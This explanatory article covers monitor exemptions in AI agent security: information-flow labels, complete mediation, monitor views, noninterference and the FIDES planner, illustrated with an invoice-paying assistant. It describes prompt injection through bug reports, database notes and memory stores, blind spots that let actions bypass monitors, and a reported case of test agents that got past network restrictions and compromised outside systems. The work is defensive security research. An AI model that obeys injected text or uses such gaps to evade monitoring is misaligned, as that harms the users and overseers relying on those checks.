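# Exempting data from monitoring in AI agent security policies

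## Agents, monitors and the reasons for leaving data unchecked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or make a payment. It chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Some steps can do lasting damage, so developers usually add a monitor, which examines the agent's inputs or proposed actions and can warn, block or escalate to a person. Product documentation often calls the monitor a guardrail.

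Most monitors leave something unchecked. A developer may exempt documents from a trusted folder, tools that only read data, or everything returned by the company's own systems. The safety of an exemption depends on what the exempt data can influence. Computer scientists have studied that question since the 1970s in the field of information-flow control. The field has methods for labeling data with its origin and permitted audience, and for carrying those labels through a computation. It also defines what it means for one piece of data to have no effect on another, a property called noninterference. Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI agents.

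### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such agents run. The application keeps a conversation history in which every message has a role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the request, *assistant* for the model's output and *tool* for whatever a tool returned. At each turn the application sends the history to the model. The model replies either with text for the user, which ends the run, or with a request to call a named tool with particular arguments. The model cannot make the call itself, so the application makes it, appends the result to the history and sends the longer history back. A monitor can therefore check a tool's result before it enters the history, and a requested call before the application executes it.

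The application flattens the history into a single string before the model processes it, so the roles are not a real barrier between instructions and data. Text inside a tool result can then act on the agent as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on a public code repository. One report describes a plausible build failure and ends with a paragraph made to look like a system notice, containing a request for the agent to publish the contents of a secrets file. A human reader would notice the strange footer, but the model receives the complaint and the notice as one run of text, with no difference in syntax to separate them.

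This attacker needs no access to the model. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. They also assume that the attacker can only alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls.

How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the coding agents available in July 2026, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no monitor and 5.83% with OpenAI's monitor. Against Anthropic's models, the average was 0.09% without a monitor, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded with one. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks were new to every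 system in the test. An attacker who can practise against the deployed agent and its monitor may do better.

### An assistant that pays invoices

One example is an office assistant that pays a company's suppliers. When a supplier emails an invoice, the assistant reads the order number and claimed amount from the email, looks up the order in the company's purchasing database, and calls the payment tool if the invoice matches the order. Payment is the consequential action, meaning a tool call whose effects the security policy protects. Money should go only to the right account and only in the agreed amount.

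A filter scans every incoming email for injected instructions but does not scan what the database returns, because the database is internal. Purchasing staff enter the goods, the price and the bank details of each order, but suppliers fill in the delivery-notes field through a web portal ("second pallet follows Tuesday"). When the assistant looks up an order, the notes come back with everything else, and the model reads them as part of an internal record.

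The assumption behind this exemption is common. Costa and colleagues use a search of a corporate database as their example of a tool whose results are confidential and trusted. Microsoft's developer documentation gives an internal API, a programming interface to a company's own systems, as an example of typical trusted data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an account of prototypes built with the code-hosting service GitHub, treats files and issues from private repositories as trusted. These are sensible first approximations, but they are based on where data is stored, while security depends on who can write it. An internal system that accepts text from outside can hold data written by outsiders.

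Something similar happened to ChatGPT's macOS application, which has a Memories feature that stores facts about the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes how text from an untrusted website or document could enter that store and make the application send the user's later conversations to an outside server.

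### Three kinds of monitor

An input filter examines text before the agent's model reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one used in that mode of its coding agent, a probe that scans web pages, file contents and other tool results. When something resembles an injection, the probe adds a warning to the model's context and passes the text along. Other filters block such text. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a guardrail that, according to its documentation, developers can set to check only the user's prompt and not search results or conversation history. An input filter can't base its decision on what the agent later does with the text.

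An action classifier evaluates a proposed tool call before the application executes it. It is typically a second language model that compares the call with what the user asked for. Its verdict can depend only on the monitor's view, the part of the run that it receives, which may be the whole transcript or much less.

Label rules do not depend on wording. Each piece of data carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it, and ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. Microsoft describes the procedure as labelling the data, propagating the labels to whatever the agent derives from it, and checking them before acting. The propagation step is called taint tracking.

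Filters and classifiers built on language models can misjudge a text, and an attacker can write text that makes them do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that such a monitor has no precise specification of what it will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the intended policy. A label rule always gives the same result for the same labels, however the text is worded, but it is only as reliable as those labels. Microsoft's released framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label it, a default that Microsoft has invited users to debate.

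An exemption therefore works differently in each design. An input filter skips a source. An action classifier receives a shortened transcript or does not check calls to certain tools. In a label system, someone declares a source trusted, and every later check relies on that label without verifying it.

### Labels and how they combine

A label has two parts. Confidentiality records who may read the data and integrity records who may have influenced it. In the simplest version each part has two values, public or secret and trusted or untrusted, which gives four possible labels:

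| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The company's published payment terms | The agreed price, entered by purchasing staff |
| **Untrusted** | A supplier's web page | A summary that draws on both the agreed price and a supplier's email |

The four labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a least element above both. Data may flow upwards, towards tighter restrictions. Public data may go anywhere secret data may go, and trusted data may be used anywhere untrusted data may be used, but not the reverse. So (trusted, public) is at the bottom and (untrusted, secret) is at the top. Between them are (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), neither of which is above the other.

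When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least label above both. This construction comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which showed why the combining operation has to be a least upper bound. The result must be at least as restricted as each input, or a program could remove the restrictions on a secret by adding zero to it. It should also be no more restricted than that requires, so if both inputs may flow to some destination, their combination may too.

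Take an order record from the invoice example. The price is (trusted, secret). The delivery note is (untrusted, public), since an outsider wrote it and already knows what it contains. The record as a whole therefore has the label

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

Richer labels list people by name, and the join intersects the sets of permitted readers and unites the sets of possible writers. Suppose the buyer and the accounts department may read the price, and both of them and the supplier may read the note. Only the buyer and accounts may then read the record that combines the two. If the buyer wrote the price and the supplier wrote the note, both may have influenced the record. Microsoft applies the same rule to an inbox in which Alex has one email shared with Priya and another shared with Marco. A reply that draws on both emails is readable by {Alex, Priya}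 ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent must not send it to Marco on its own authority, even though there has been no attack.

The system of Costa and colleagues relies mainly on two policies. A consequential tool call may proceed only if the call and all its arguments are labeled trusted. A call that sends data out may proceed only if everyone who can read the destination may read the data. Exempting the purchasing database means labeling the whole record (trusted, secret). The "trusted" label is wrong for the supplier-written notes, and the payment policy depends on that label. The framework accepts a separate label on each field of a tool's result, so a developer could mark the notes untrusted and leave the price trusted, but would have to know that suppliers write the notes.

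### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, the classical rule of computer security, allows no exemptions. It is one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences that bear directly on agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

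An exemption relies on a past judgement. Somebody once decided, perhaps correctly, that the purchasing database was harmless, and the monitor applies that decision at every lookup. If the company opens the delivery-notes field to suppliers a year later, the exemption stays in place.

Agent designers have restated the principle for both actions and inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires every request that crosses the security boundary to pass through a reference monitor, the trusted component that permits or rejects it. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* sets a goal of letting no user message, tool output, retrieved document or memory reach the agent's reasoning unchecked. It describes the least mature deployments as checking only what the user types and trusting the rest.

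Both goals are hard to meet. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a single agent action may affect several tools, delegated agents and outside services, so a check on the initial call can miss most of what follows. OpenAI met this problem during internal evaluations in which it had disabled some model-level safeguards. Its network restrictions guarded every direct connection the agents had, but not the indirect one through a shared service for fetching software packages, which could make outbound requests on their behalf. The agents went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

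Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation may signal a problem, and the designer should review it to make sure the problem is accounted for or unimportant. This is a reasonable standard for exemptions too. It allows them, but whoever grants one has to justify it.

### Why designers exempt data anyway

Checks slow agents down and cost money. Anthropic lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without a call to its action classifier, so that routine coding isn't delayed. Each call to the classifier uses extra tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for their models. Label checks are lighter but still add some overhead to every tool call, and Microsoft advises developers to skip them when all inputs come from a single trusted source, or when the agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome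 is a wrong answer. Anthropic also relies on version control, which lets a person review the exempt edits afterwards, and Microsoft relies on the low stakes, but neither reason applies to an irreversible payment.

False alarms are probably the more pressing reason. When Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the flagged calls cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second check also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, although these figures are rough with so few cases. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 checked calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent.

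People respond to false alarms by switching the monitor off or ignoring it. AWS warns that over-broad filters push teams to weaken or disable them. When people approve commands one at a time, Anthropic found, they accept 97% of requests. It also found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written a standing rule to let some shell commands run without approval. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected a plainly dangerous command planted by the researchers, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline suggests that a well-chosen exemption can strengthen the remaining checks by saving the reviewer's attention for calls that matter.

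Label rules also raise false alarms, because nobody yet knows how to trace reliably which parts of its input a language model used. Cautious systems therefore give the model's output the join of the labels on everything it has read. One harmless supplier email makes the rest of the run untrusted, and the policy then blocks a legitimate payment. The easiest way to get the agent working again is to declare more sources trusted.

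Privacy can also be a reason for an exemption, because a monitor is one more recipient of the data. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent needs permission to disclose a document, not just to read it, before passing it to a hosted service. The same must be true for a monitor that another company runs. Monitors also keep records. The audit trail that AWS recommends stores the inputs and outputs behind each decision, and AWS lists audit logs among the places where personal data can leak. A company might reasonably decide never to send payroll files outside its network for scanning. But it could also mask the sensitive fields or run the monitor on its own machines, so privacy seldom requires a complete exemption.

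Finally, a designer may withhold text from a monitor because the text could be hostile. If the monitor is built on a language model, a prompt injection that takes over the agent may take over the monitor too. Anthropic removes tool results from its action classifier's view for this reason. It also removes the agent's own prose, so that its arguments cannot lead the classifier to approve an action. Unlike exemptions made for cost or convenience, which usually assume the data is harmless, this one is made because the data may be dangerous, and the agent still reads it.

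## How an exemption creates an unmonitored channel

Every exemption creates some runs of an agent that the monitor cannot distinguish. This is harmless unless the security policy allows one of those runs and forbids another. In that case, the exemption opens an unmonitored channel, a path by which exempt data can change an outcome the policy protects without changing the monitor's verdict.

### The monitor's view

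A trace is the ordered record of what happened in a run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), it consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. A monitor that checks a proposed action receives a view v(t), which is some part of the trace t up to that point, perhaps shortened or summarised. The monitor applies a decision rule f, which may be a list of approved accounts or another language model, and its verdict is f(v(t)). Control engineers use the same construction. In *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026), a supervisor that observes only some events is a function from the observed events to the set of events it permits next.

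An exemption is a choice of v that leaves something out. When the invoice assistant's developer exempts the purchasing database, the monitor receives every trace without the database's results. Exempting an action has a stronger effect because the application then carries out the action without calling the monitor. This is equivalent to a monitor that has an empty view and always returns "allow".

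A rule may also ignore part of what it receives. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares two checks on an agent that posts data to a web service. A guard that inspects the proposed call receives the service's name and the body of the message. A sandbox, which limits the running program's access to files and the network, receives only the network destination. But a guard whose rule uses only the service's name gains nothing from receiving the body, so v(t) should include only what the rule uses. A payment check that receives the full call but compares only the supplier's name has in effect exempted the amount, even though nobody wrote that exemption down.

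### When a policy survives an exemption

Let p(t) be the policy's correct answer for trace t, either allow or block. A policy survives an exemption if some monitor with the remaining view could enforce it without error. This is possible exactly when

v(t) = v(t′) implies p(t) = p(t′)

for every two traces that can occur in the deployment. The proof takes two lines:

- If v(t) = v(t′), then f(v(t)) = f(v(t′)) for any rule f, so the monitor gives both runs the same verdict and is wrong about one of them unless p(t) = p(t′).
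- If the condition holds, define f(w) as the policy's answer for any trace whose view is w. It makes no difference which trace we pick, so f is a well-defined rule and always gives the right answer.

Ferrando (2026) proves this for AI agents in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* and calls such a view property-sufficient. The proof holds for any f, so a more capable monitor can't fix a policy that fails the condition. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good monitor either, since the deployed rule may be much worse than the best one available.

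The condition covers traces that "can occur in the deployment", and these can change over time. If the company later opens the delivery-notes field to suppliers, new traces become possible, and an exemption that used to satisfy the condition may no longer do so.

When the condition fails, the designer has to choose between missed violations and false alarms. Ferrando shows both in a test with an agent that handles computer incidents and needs approval for each incident before sending out a report on it. With the full view, the monitors blocked all six of the agent's unsafe reporting requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the view, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approval and a report for A, and the report went out. In another variant, the monitor received the reporting requests but no approvals,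 and it blocked both safe reports.

Leaving out harmless events can cause errors too. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six steps. If the monitor's view omits routine diagnostic steps, the monitor counts fewer steps, so an old approval looks recent.

### Three exemptions for the same invoice

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay $4,000 to a supplier's account. The policy requires the amount and the account to match what purchasing staff agreed to. The supplier's delivery note may contain a prompt injection.

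**The monitor receives the action but not its cause.** It reads the proposed payment but nothing that the database returned. The same payment is correct if the agreed price is $4,000 and wrong if it is $400, so the monitor can't tell these two runs apart and can't enforce the policy. It fails because it lacks the price, not because it lacks the note. If the developer exempts only the note and sends the monitor the price and bank details straight from the database, any two runs that look the same to the monitor have the same order and payment, so it can enforce the policy. An injection in the note may still take over the agent, but the monitor can block the wrong payment without knowing why the agent proposed it. Anthropic's action classifier, which does not receive tool results, relies on a similar arrangement.

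A different policy might forbid suppliers from influencing *when* they get paid. Checking that rule requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if the note had been different, so a monitor can't do it from one run, even with the complete trace.

**The monitor receives neither the injected instruction nor the edit it causes.** Suppose the assistant can also correct order records, and the developer exempts these edits because the database is internal. An injected note could then lead the assistant to change the bank details on an order. When the assistant later proposes the payment, the monitor compares it with the order and finds that they match. The monitor can't distinguish this run from one in which purchasing staff updated the details, because it doesn't receive the assistant's edit.

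The documentation for commercial frameworks describes gaps of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in a chain of agents run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer, so any agent in between has neither. Developers can attach guardrails to individual tools, but according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these do not apply to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect.

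**The agent doesn't receive the data either.** The lookup tool can drop the delivery note before returning the order, or store it in a variable that the model can pass along by reference without reading it. The note then can't influence the payment, provided that the model receives nothing else that depends on it, such as a summary. Both policies still hold, including the one about timing. The assistant is less useful, however, because it can no longer tell anyone that the second pallet arrives on Tuesday.

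### How accurate a partly blind monitor can be

Many views give a monitor some evidence about whether a run is permitted or forbidden, but not enough to be certain. Suppose the monitor checks permitted and forbidden runs equally often. Let P₀ be the distribution of views in permitted runs and P₁ the distribution in forbidden ones. The total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of views. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

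If A is the set of views that the monitor approves, then it is right about a share P₀(A) of the permitted runs and 1 − P₁(A) of the forbidden ones. Its accuracy is

½ P₀(A) + ½ (1 − P₁(A)) = ½ + ½ (P₀(A) − P₁(A)) ≤ (1 + TV)/2.

A monitor reaches this bound by approving exactly those views that are more likely in permitted runs. As an example, take a payment monitor that learns only whether the company has paid the receiving account before:

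| Permitted runs that use a known account | Forbidden runs that use a known account | TV | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

In the middle row, the best monitor approves known accounts and blocks new ones. It correctly classifies 90% of permitted runs and 60% of forbidden runs, for an average of 75%.

Forbidden runs are rare in real use. If they make up one run in a thousand, this monitor raises about 170 false alarms for every violation it stops. The attacker also has some control over P₁. If every forbidden payment went to a known account, TV in the middle row would fall to 0.1 and the best possible accuracy to 55%. A TV distance measured on past attacks is therefore no guarantee against new ones unless the survival condition holds. Under that condition, permitted and forbidden runs never share a view,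 so TV is 1 whatever the attacker does.

### What language-model monitors do with their view

The bound is a classical result in statistics. Xu (2026) used it in *The Oversight Gap* to measure how much of the available information language-model monitors use. In the study, several customers share a service. A user asks an assistant for one of 40 kinds of personal data, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. The monitor reads the request and the answer, and must decide whether the value is the user's own or has leaked from another customer's data.

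Each kind of data has four equally plausible values. In the hardest version, Xu draws two at random and flips a coin to decide which belongs to the user and which to the other customer. The answers then have the same distribution with and without a leak, so TV is 0. To raise TV, Xu takes some of the leaked values from a different kind of data, so a user who asks for a delivery address might get the blood type O+. TV is 0.5 if half of the leaks are like this and 1 if all of them are.

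At TV = 0, all nine models that Xu tested scored about 50%, as the bound requires. At TV = 1, a score of 100% was possible, and a 20-line program achieved it by checking each answer against the list of valid values. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu calls this shortfall the oversight gap. Xu reduced it substantially by adding one instruction, which told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the request. Among the seven models tested with this instruction, average accuracy at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference at TV = 0.

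The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2024 or 2025. Current models would probably notice more of the misplaced blood types, so the 60.9% figure is weak evidence of how a monitor deployed today would perform. The result at TV = 0 still applies because it holds for any model.

Xu also tried giving the monitors more to work with:

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
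|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (asked to imagine a second run) |
| A second run with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Giving the monitor a real second run or the true value helped a good deal, but mainly when Xu also told it what to compare. This suggests giving the invoice assistant's payment monitor the agreed price and an explicit instruction to check the payment against it.

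Comparing two answers also creates exemptions, because someone must decide which parts to compare. When monitors compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in a detail that the assistant mentioned in passing. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but also flagged 75.7% of harmless answers, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

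Xu's tasks are artificial, but Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar pattern when models checked statements against source documents. Three judge models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, where guessing gives 50%, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Even the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The most relevant 11% of the source was enough to preserve 98% of the judges' ability to find errors. A large exemption can thus weaken monitoring very little if the monitor still receives the information its decision depends on.

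It is easy to misjudge what information is missing from a monitor's view. In an earlier version of the benchmark, for which Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could therefore beat chance by guessing that value, yet two leading language models had certified all 40 tasks as impossible to decide from one run. Xu advises proving such claims mechanically, which also seems sensible for a claim that an exemption is harmless.

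### Which actions reach a monitor

Xu's monitors at least received every answer. Deployed monitors often receive no record of an action at all, because the agent can act by routes that do not pass them. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 such routes through an agent's harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls. They include calls to remote tool servers, direct network connections and background processes that keep running after a tool call ends. The number of routes that a control can check depends on its position:

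| Position of the control | Routes it checks, of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | The full content of each request |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tool servers | 3 | The full content of each request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

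These counts come from analysis of the designs and omit routes where the answer depends on the company's setup. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in the positions with narrower coverage. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles nearly everything a program does to files or the network, but a control there has little information about what an operation means. It could record that the invoice assistant connected to the payment service, but not whether the payment was $4,000 or $400.

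guardscope is also a tool for testing a control's coverage. It first predicts from a control's source code which routes the control can check. It then replays a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, and compares the control's log with the record of a separate sensor in the kernel. It classes each action as *checked* if the control evaluated it, *bypassed* if the action took effect without evaluation, and *prevented* if something outside the policy stopped it, such as a network block. Before each run, the tool confirms that the control refuses an action it is supposed to refuse, so that a control that has not finished starting up doesn't count as a gap.

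Toyoda and colleagues ran every design on a harness called Pi, then repeated one design on a second harness, OpenClaw, and got the same counts. When they combined Pi's permission system with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the controls checked all seven tool calls in the set. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions, killing one process as it started, but missed one network message and all seven tool calls. It could in principle have checked far more from the kernel, but a kernel control covers only the operations its developers have connected it to.

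The 15 test actions use only four of the 15 routes, so the analysis of the other 11 is untested. "Checked" means only that the control evaluated the action, and a badly written policy may still allow actions it should block.

### Adding a second monitor

Another monitor can cover the gap left by an exemption if it can distinguish between the runs that the first monitor cannot.

A second monitor that sees the same data does not close the unmonitored channel. It may correct some of the first monitor's mistakes of judgement, but this benefit is smaller than it looks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. After the usual statistical correction for correlated errors,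 the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Monitors that check different things can do much better. In another of Ferrando's experiments, a scripted agent made six unsafe and 28 safe requests. One monitor tracked whether approvals and backups were recent enough, and the other read the destination and text of outgoing reports. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe requests, but not the same two. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe requests.

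In the guardscope results, five of the 15 routes cross no checkpoint outside the kernel, so combining gateways with harness permissions leaves all five open. But the harness permissions and gateway checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that they missed. Running all three together should have covered 14 of the 15 test actions.

Even monitors with complementary views may fail if each must decide on its own. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives a small mathematical example that translates well to invoices. Suppose each approval allows the assistant to make one payment, and one monitor receives only the approvals while another receives only the payments. The assistant gets one approval and pays twice. What the approvals monitor receives is consistent with a correct run of one approval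 and one payment, and what the payments monitor receives is consistent with a correct run of two of each, so neither can detect the extra payment. If each monitor blocked every run that might be incorrect, they would block correct payments too. A single monitor that received both lists could count the entries and stop the second payment.

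## Noninterference: when exempt data can do no harm

An exemption needs no second monitor if noninterference holds, that is, if the exempt data can't affect anything the policy protects. For secrecy, noninterference means that secret data doesn't affect what outsiders receive, and for integrity, that untrusted data doesn't affect protected decisions. If the invoice assistant had both properties, changing the agreed price wouldn't affect anything a supplier can observe, and changing a supplier's delivery note wouldn't affect any payment.

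### From deleted commands to pairs of runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the property for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. In their model, each command changes the state of the machine, and each user receives an output that depends on the state. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let w∖G be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with user u if

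output to u after w = output to u after w∖G

for every possible sequence w. The definition also works for a set of commands. Suppose a file does not exist at the start, and the commands for creating and changing it do not interfere with u. The system must then always tell u that the file doesn't exist, whatever other people have done to it.

Research on programs usually varies data instead of deleting commands. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe the aim as protecting the secret part of a program's memory from someone who observes the public part. Hold the public inputs fixed, and let s(m) be what the observer receives when the secret is m. Noninterference requires

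s(m) = s(n) for every two secret values m and n.

The integrity version has the same form, with untrusted inputs in place of secrets and protected decisions in place of the observer's view.

Either way, the definition compares runs, whereas an auditor can check a rule such as "never pay more than $10,000" by looking at one run at a time. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that a list of forbidden behaviours can't capture security properties that depend on comparing runs, such as the earlier rule against suppliers influencing when they get paid.

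### The test for an exemption

Let x be the exempt data, and let r be everything else that could affect the run, including the user's request, the other records and the model's random choices. Let C(r, x) be the list of consequential actions that take effect, with their arguments. The exempt data can do no harm if

C(r, x) = C(r, x′) for every r and every two values x and x′.

When the condition holds, no value of the data changes an outcome the policy protects, so there is no unmonitored channel.

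Noninterference differs from the survival condition in the previous section, which requires that a monitor can still enforce the policy without the exempt data. An exemption can meet either condition and fail the other. For example, if the payment monitor receives the agreed price and bank details but not the note, the policy survives because the monitor can block every wrong payment. But the exemption fails noninterference because the note still affects whether the company pays. An injected note that makes the assistant propose $40,000 leads to a blocked payment, whereas a harmless note would have led to a correct one.

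Now suppose the assistant pays whatever amount is in the supplier's email and never uses the agreed price. Changing the agreed price doesn't change any payment, so the price passes the test. But a monitor that doesn't have the agreed price can't catch an inflated invoice. Noninterference rules out harm that the exempt data causes, but the monitor may still need that data to catch harm from another source.

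### Testing with paired runs

To test this condition, a tester can run the assistant on an order, restore everything to its starting state, change only the delivery note, run the assistant again and compare the consequential actions. A difference that chance can't explain disproves noninterference.

Comparing two runs can expose a problem that a monitor of single runs misses. In the earlier example, an injected note made the assistant alter the bank details on an order. If a tester ran the assistant once with that note and once with a harmless one, the two payments would go to different accounts.

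The tester should restore the starting state and let the tools run again, because replaying recorded tool results would return the original bank details at the second lookup and hide the edit. One variation should omit the note, as in the 1982 definition, because the mere presence of a note may matter. Comparing actions is also better than comparing prose, since Xu's monitors raised false alarms when they compared whole answers.

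Randomness also makes actions harder to compare, since two runs may differ even with identical notes. Strict noninterference requires every possible list of actions to have the same probability with either note, and a tester can only estimate those probabilities. If an injection works once in 1,000 runs, a tester who does 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a success.

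Even that conclusion covers only one note. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are about 10³⁶¹ possible notes of 200 characters, so an attacker may find one that makes the assistant behave badly even if it behaved well on every note a tester tried. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) raises the same objection to benchmarks of known attacks, citing a study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses.

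Therefore, no finite number of pairs can prove noninterference for arbitrary text. A proof has to come from how the system is built. For example, if a lookup tool drops the delivery note, every later step is the same for all notes, so nobody needs to test each one.

### Why text in the model's context fails the test

Any token in a language model's context may influence its response. Once the context includes the delivery note, nobody can guarantee that the model would have requested the same payment without it. Costa and colleagues therefore take the cautious approach described earlier and label the response with the join of the labels on everything the model received.

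Costa and colleagues describe a less cautious method by Siddiqui and others, called permissive label propagation. It looks for a subset of the messages that accounts for the response. The model then generates the response again from that subset alone, and the new response takes only the subset's labels. This prevents the model from copying text from the omitted messages. Those messages may still have influenced which subset the method chose, so a small information channel could remain. Another system, RTBAS, estimates influence from the model's internal attention weights or asks a language model to judge it. A wrong estimate can remove a label that the policy needed.

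### How FIDES keeps text out of the context

The more reliable approach is to keep the text away from the model that chooses the actions. Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES that does this. A planner is the part of an agent program that decides at each turn whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. FIDES and the loop around it work as follows:

1. Every message arrives with a label. The user's request and the developer's instructions are normally (trusted, public).
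2. The planner sends the conversation history to the model, and the model's response takes the label of that history.
3. If the response requests a tool call, the loop compares the labels on the call and on each argument with the policy. The application runs the tool only if the check succeeds.
4. The result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all stored data that the tool may have read. Any stored data that the tool may have changed takes the same label.
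5. The planner compares the label on each part of the result with the label on the history. If adding a part would raise the history's label, the planner stores that part in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
6. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call. The planner then substitutes the stored value, which still has its original label.

Step 4 helps with the altered bank details. If the assistant edits an order after reading an untrusted note, the new bank details are labeled untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted account blocks the later payment. This protection works only if the database stores the label with the record between the two calls.

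Step 5 hides only the untrusted parts of a tool's result. If a tool returns a list of emails with trusted dates and untrusted subjects and bodies, the model can read the dates and gets variable names for the rest. It may also learn how many emails there are. An outsider can change that number by sending another email, so a developer who labels the list itself as trusted accepts that influence.

### Forwarding three emails to Slack

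Costa and colleagues illustrate the planner with a request to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model first asks for the emails. Nothing untrusted has entered the context yet, so the call is trusted. The two designs diverge when the emails come back:

| | Basic planner | Planner with variables |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The text of the emails | The name `#read_emails_0` |
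| Integrity of the context | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Message in the next call | Text written by the model | `#read_emails_0` |
| Integrity of the call and recipient | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Integrity of the message | Untrusted | Untrusted |

A policy that requires a trusted call and recipient blocks the first design, even when all three emails are harmless. It allows the second design if it accepts untrusted text in the message body. A stricter policy that requires every argument to be trusted would block both.

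Suppose a tester changes the text of the emails and runs the second design again. The model receives the same variable name, so the information it uses to choose the tool and the recipient is unchanged. The emails therefore don't interfere with where the message goes, but they determine what it contains. An injection in one of them would arrive intact in Slack, where another agent might read it.

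Secrecy requires a separate check because the emails may be private. Everyone who can read the Slack message must be allowed to read the emails. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. Under that rule, the assistant could forward the emails to the mailbox's owner but not to a colleague who never received them.

If the user wants a summary, some model has to read the text. The planner can pass the variable to a quarantined model, a language model without tools, and store the summary in a new untrusted variable. An email containing injected instructions might still make the summary false or empty, but it couldn't redirect the message.

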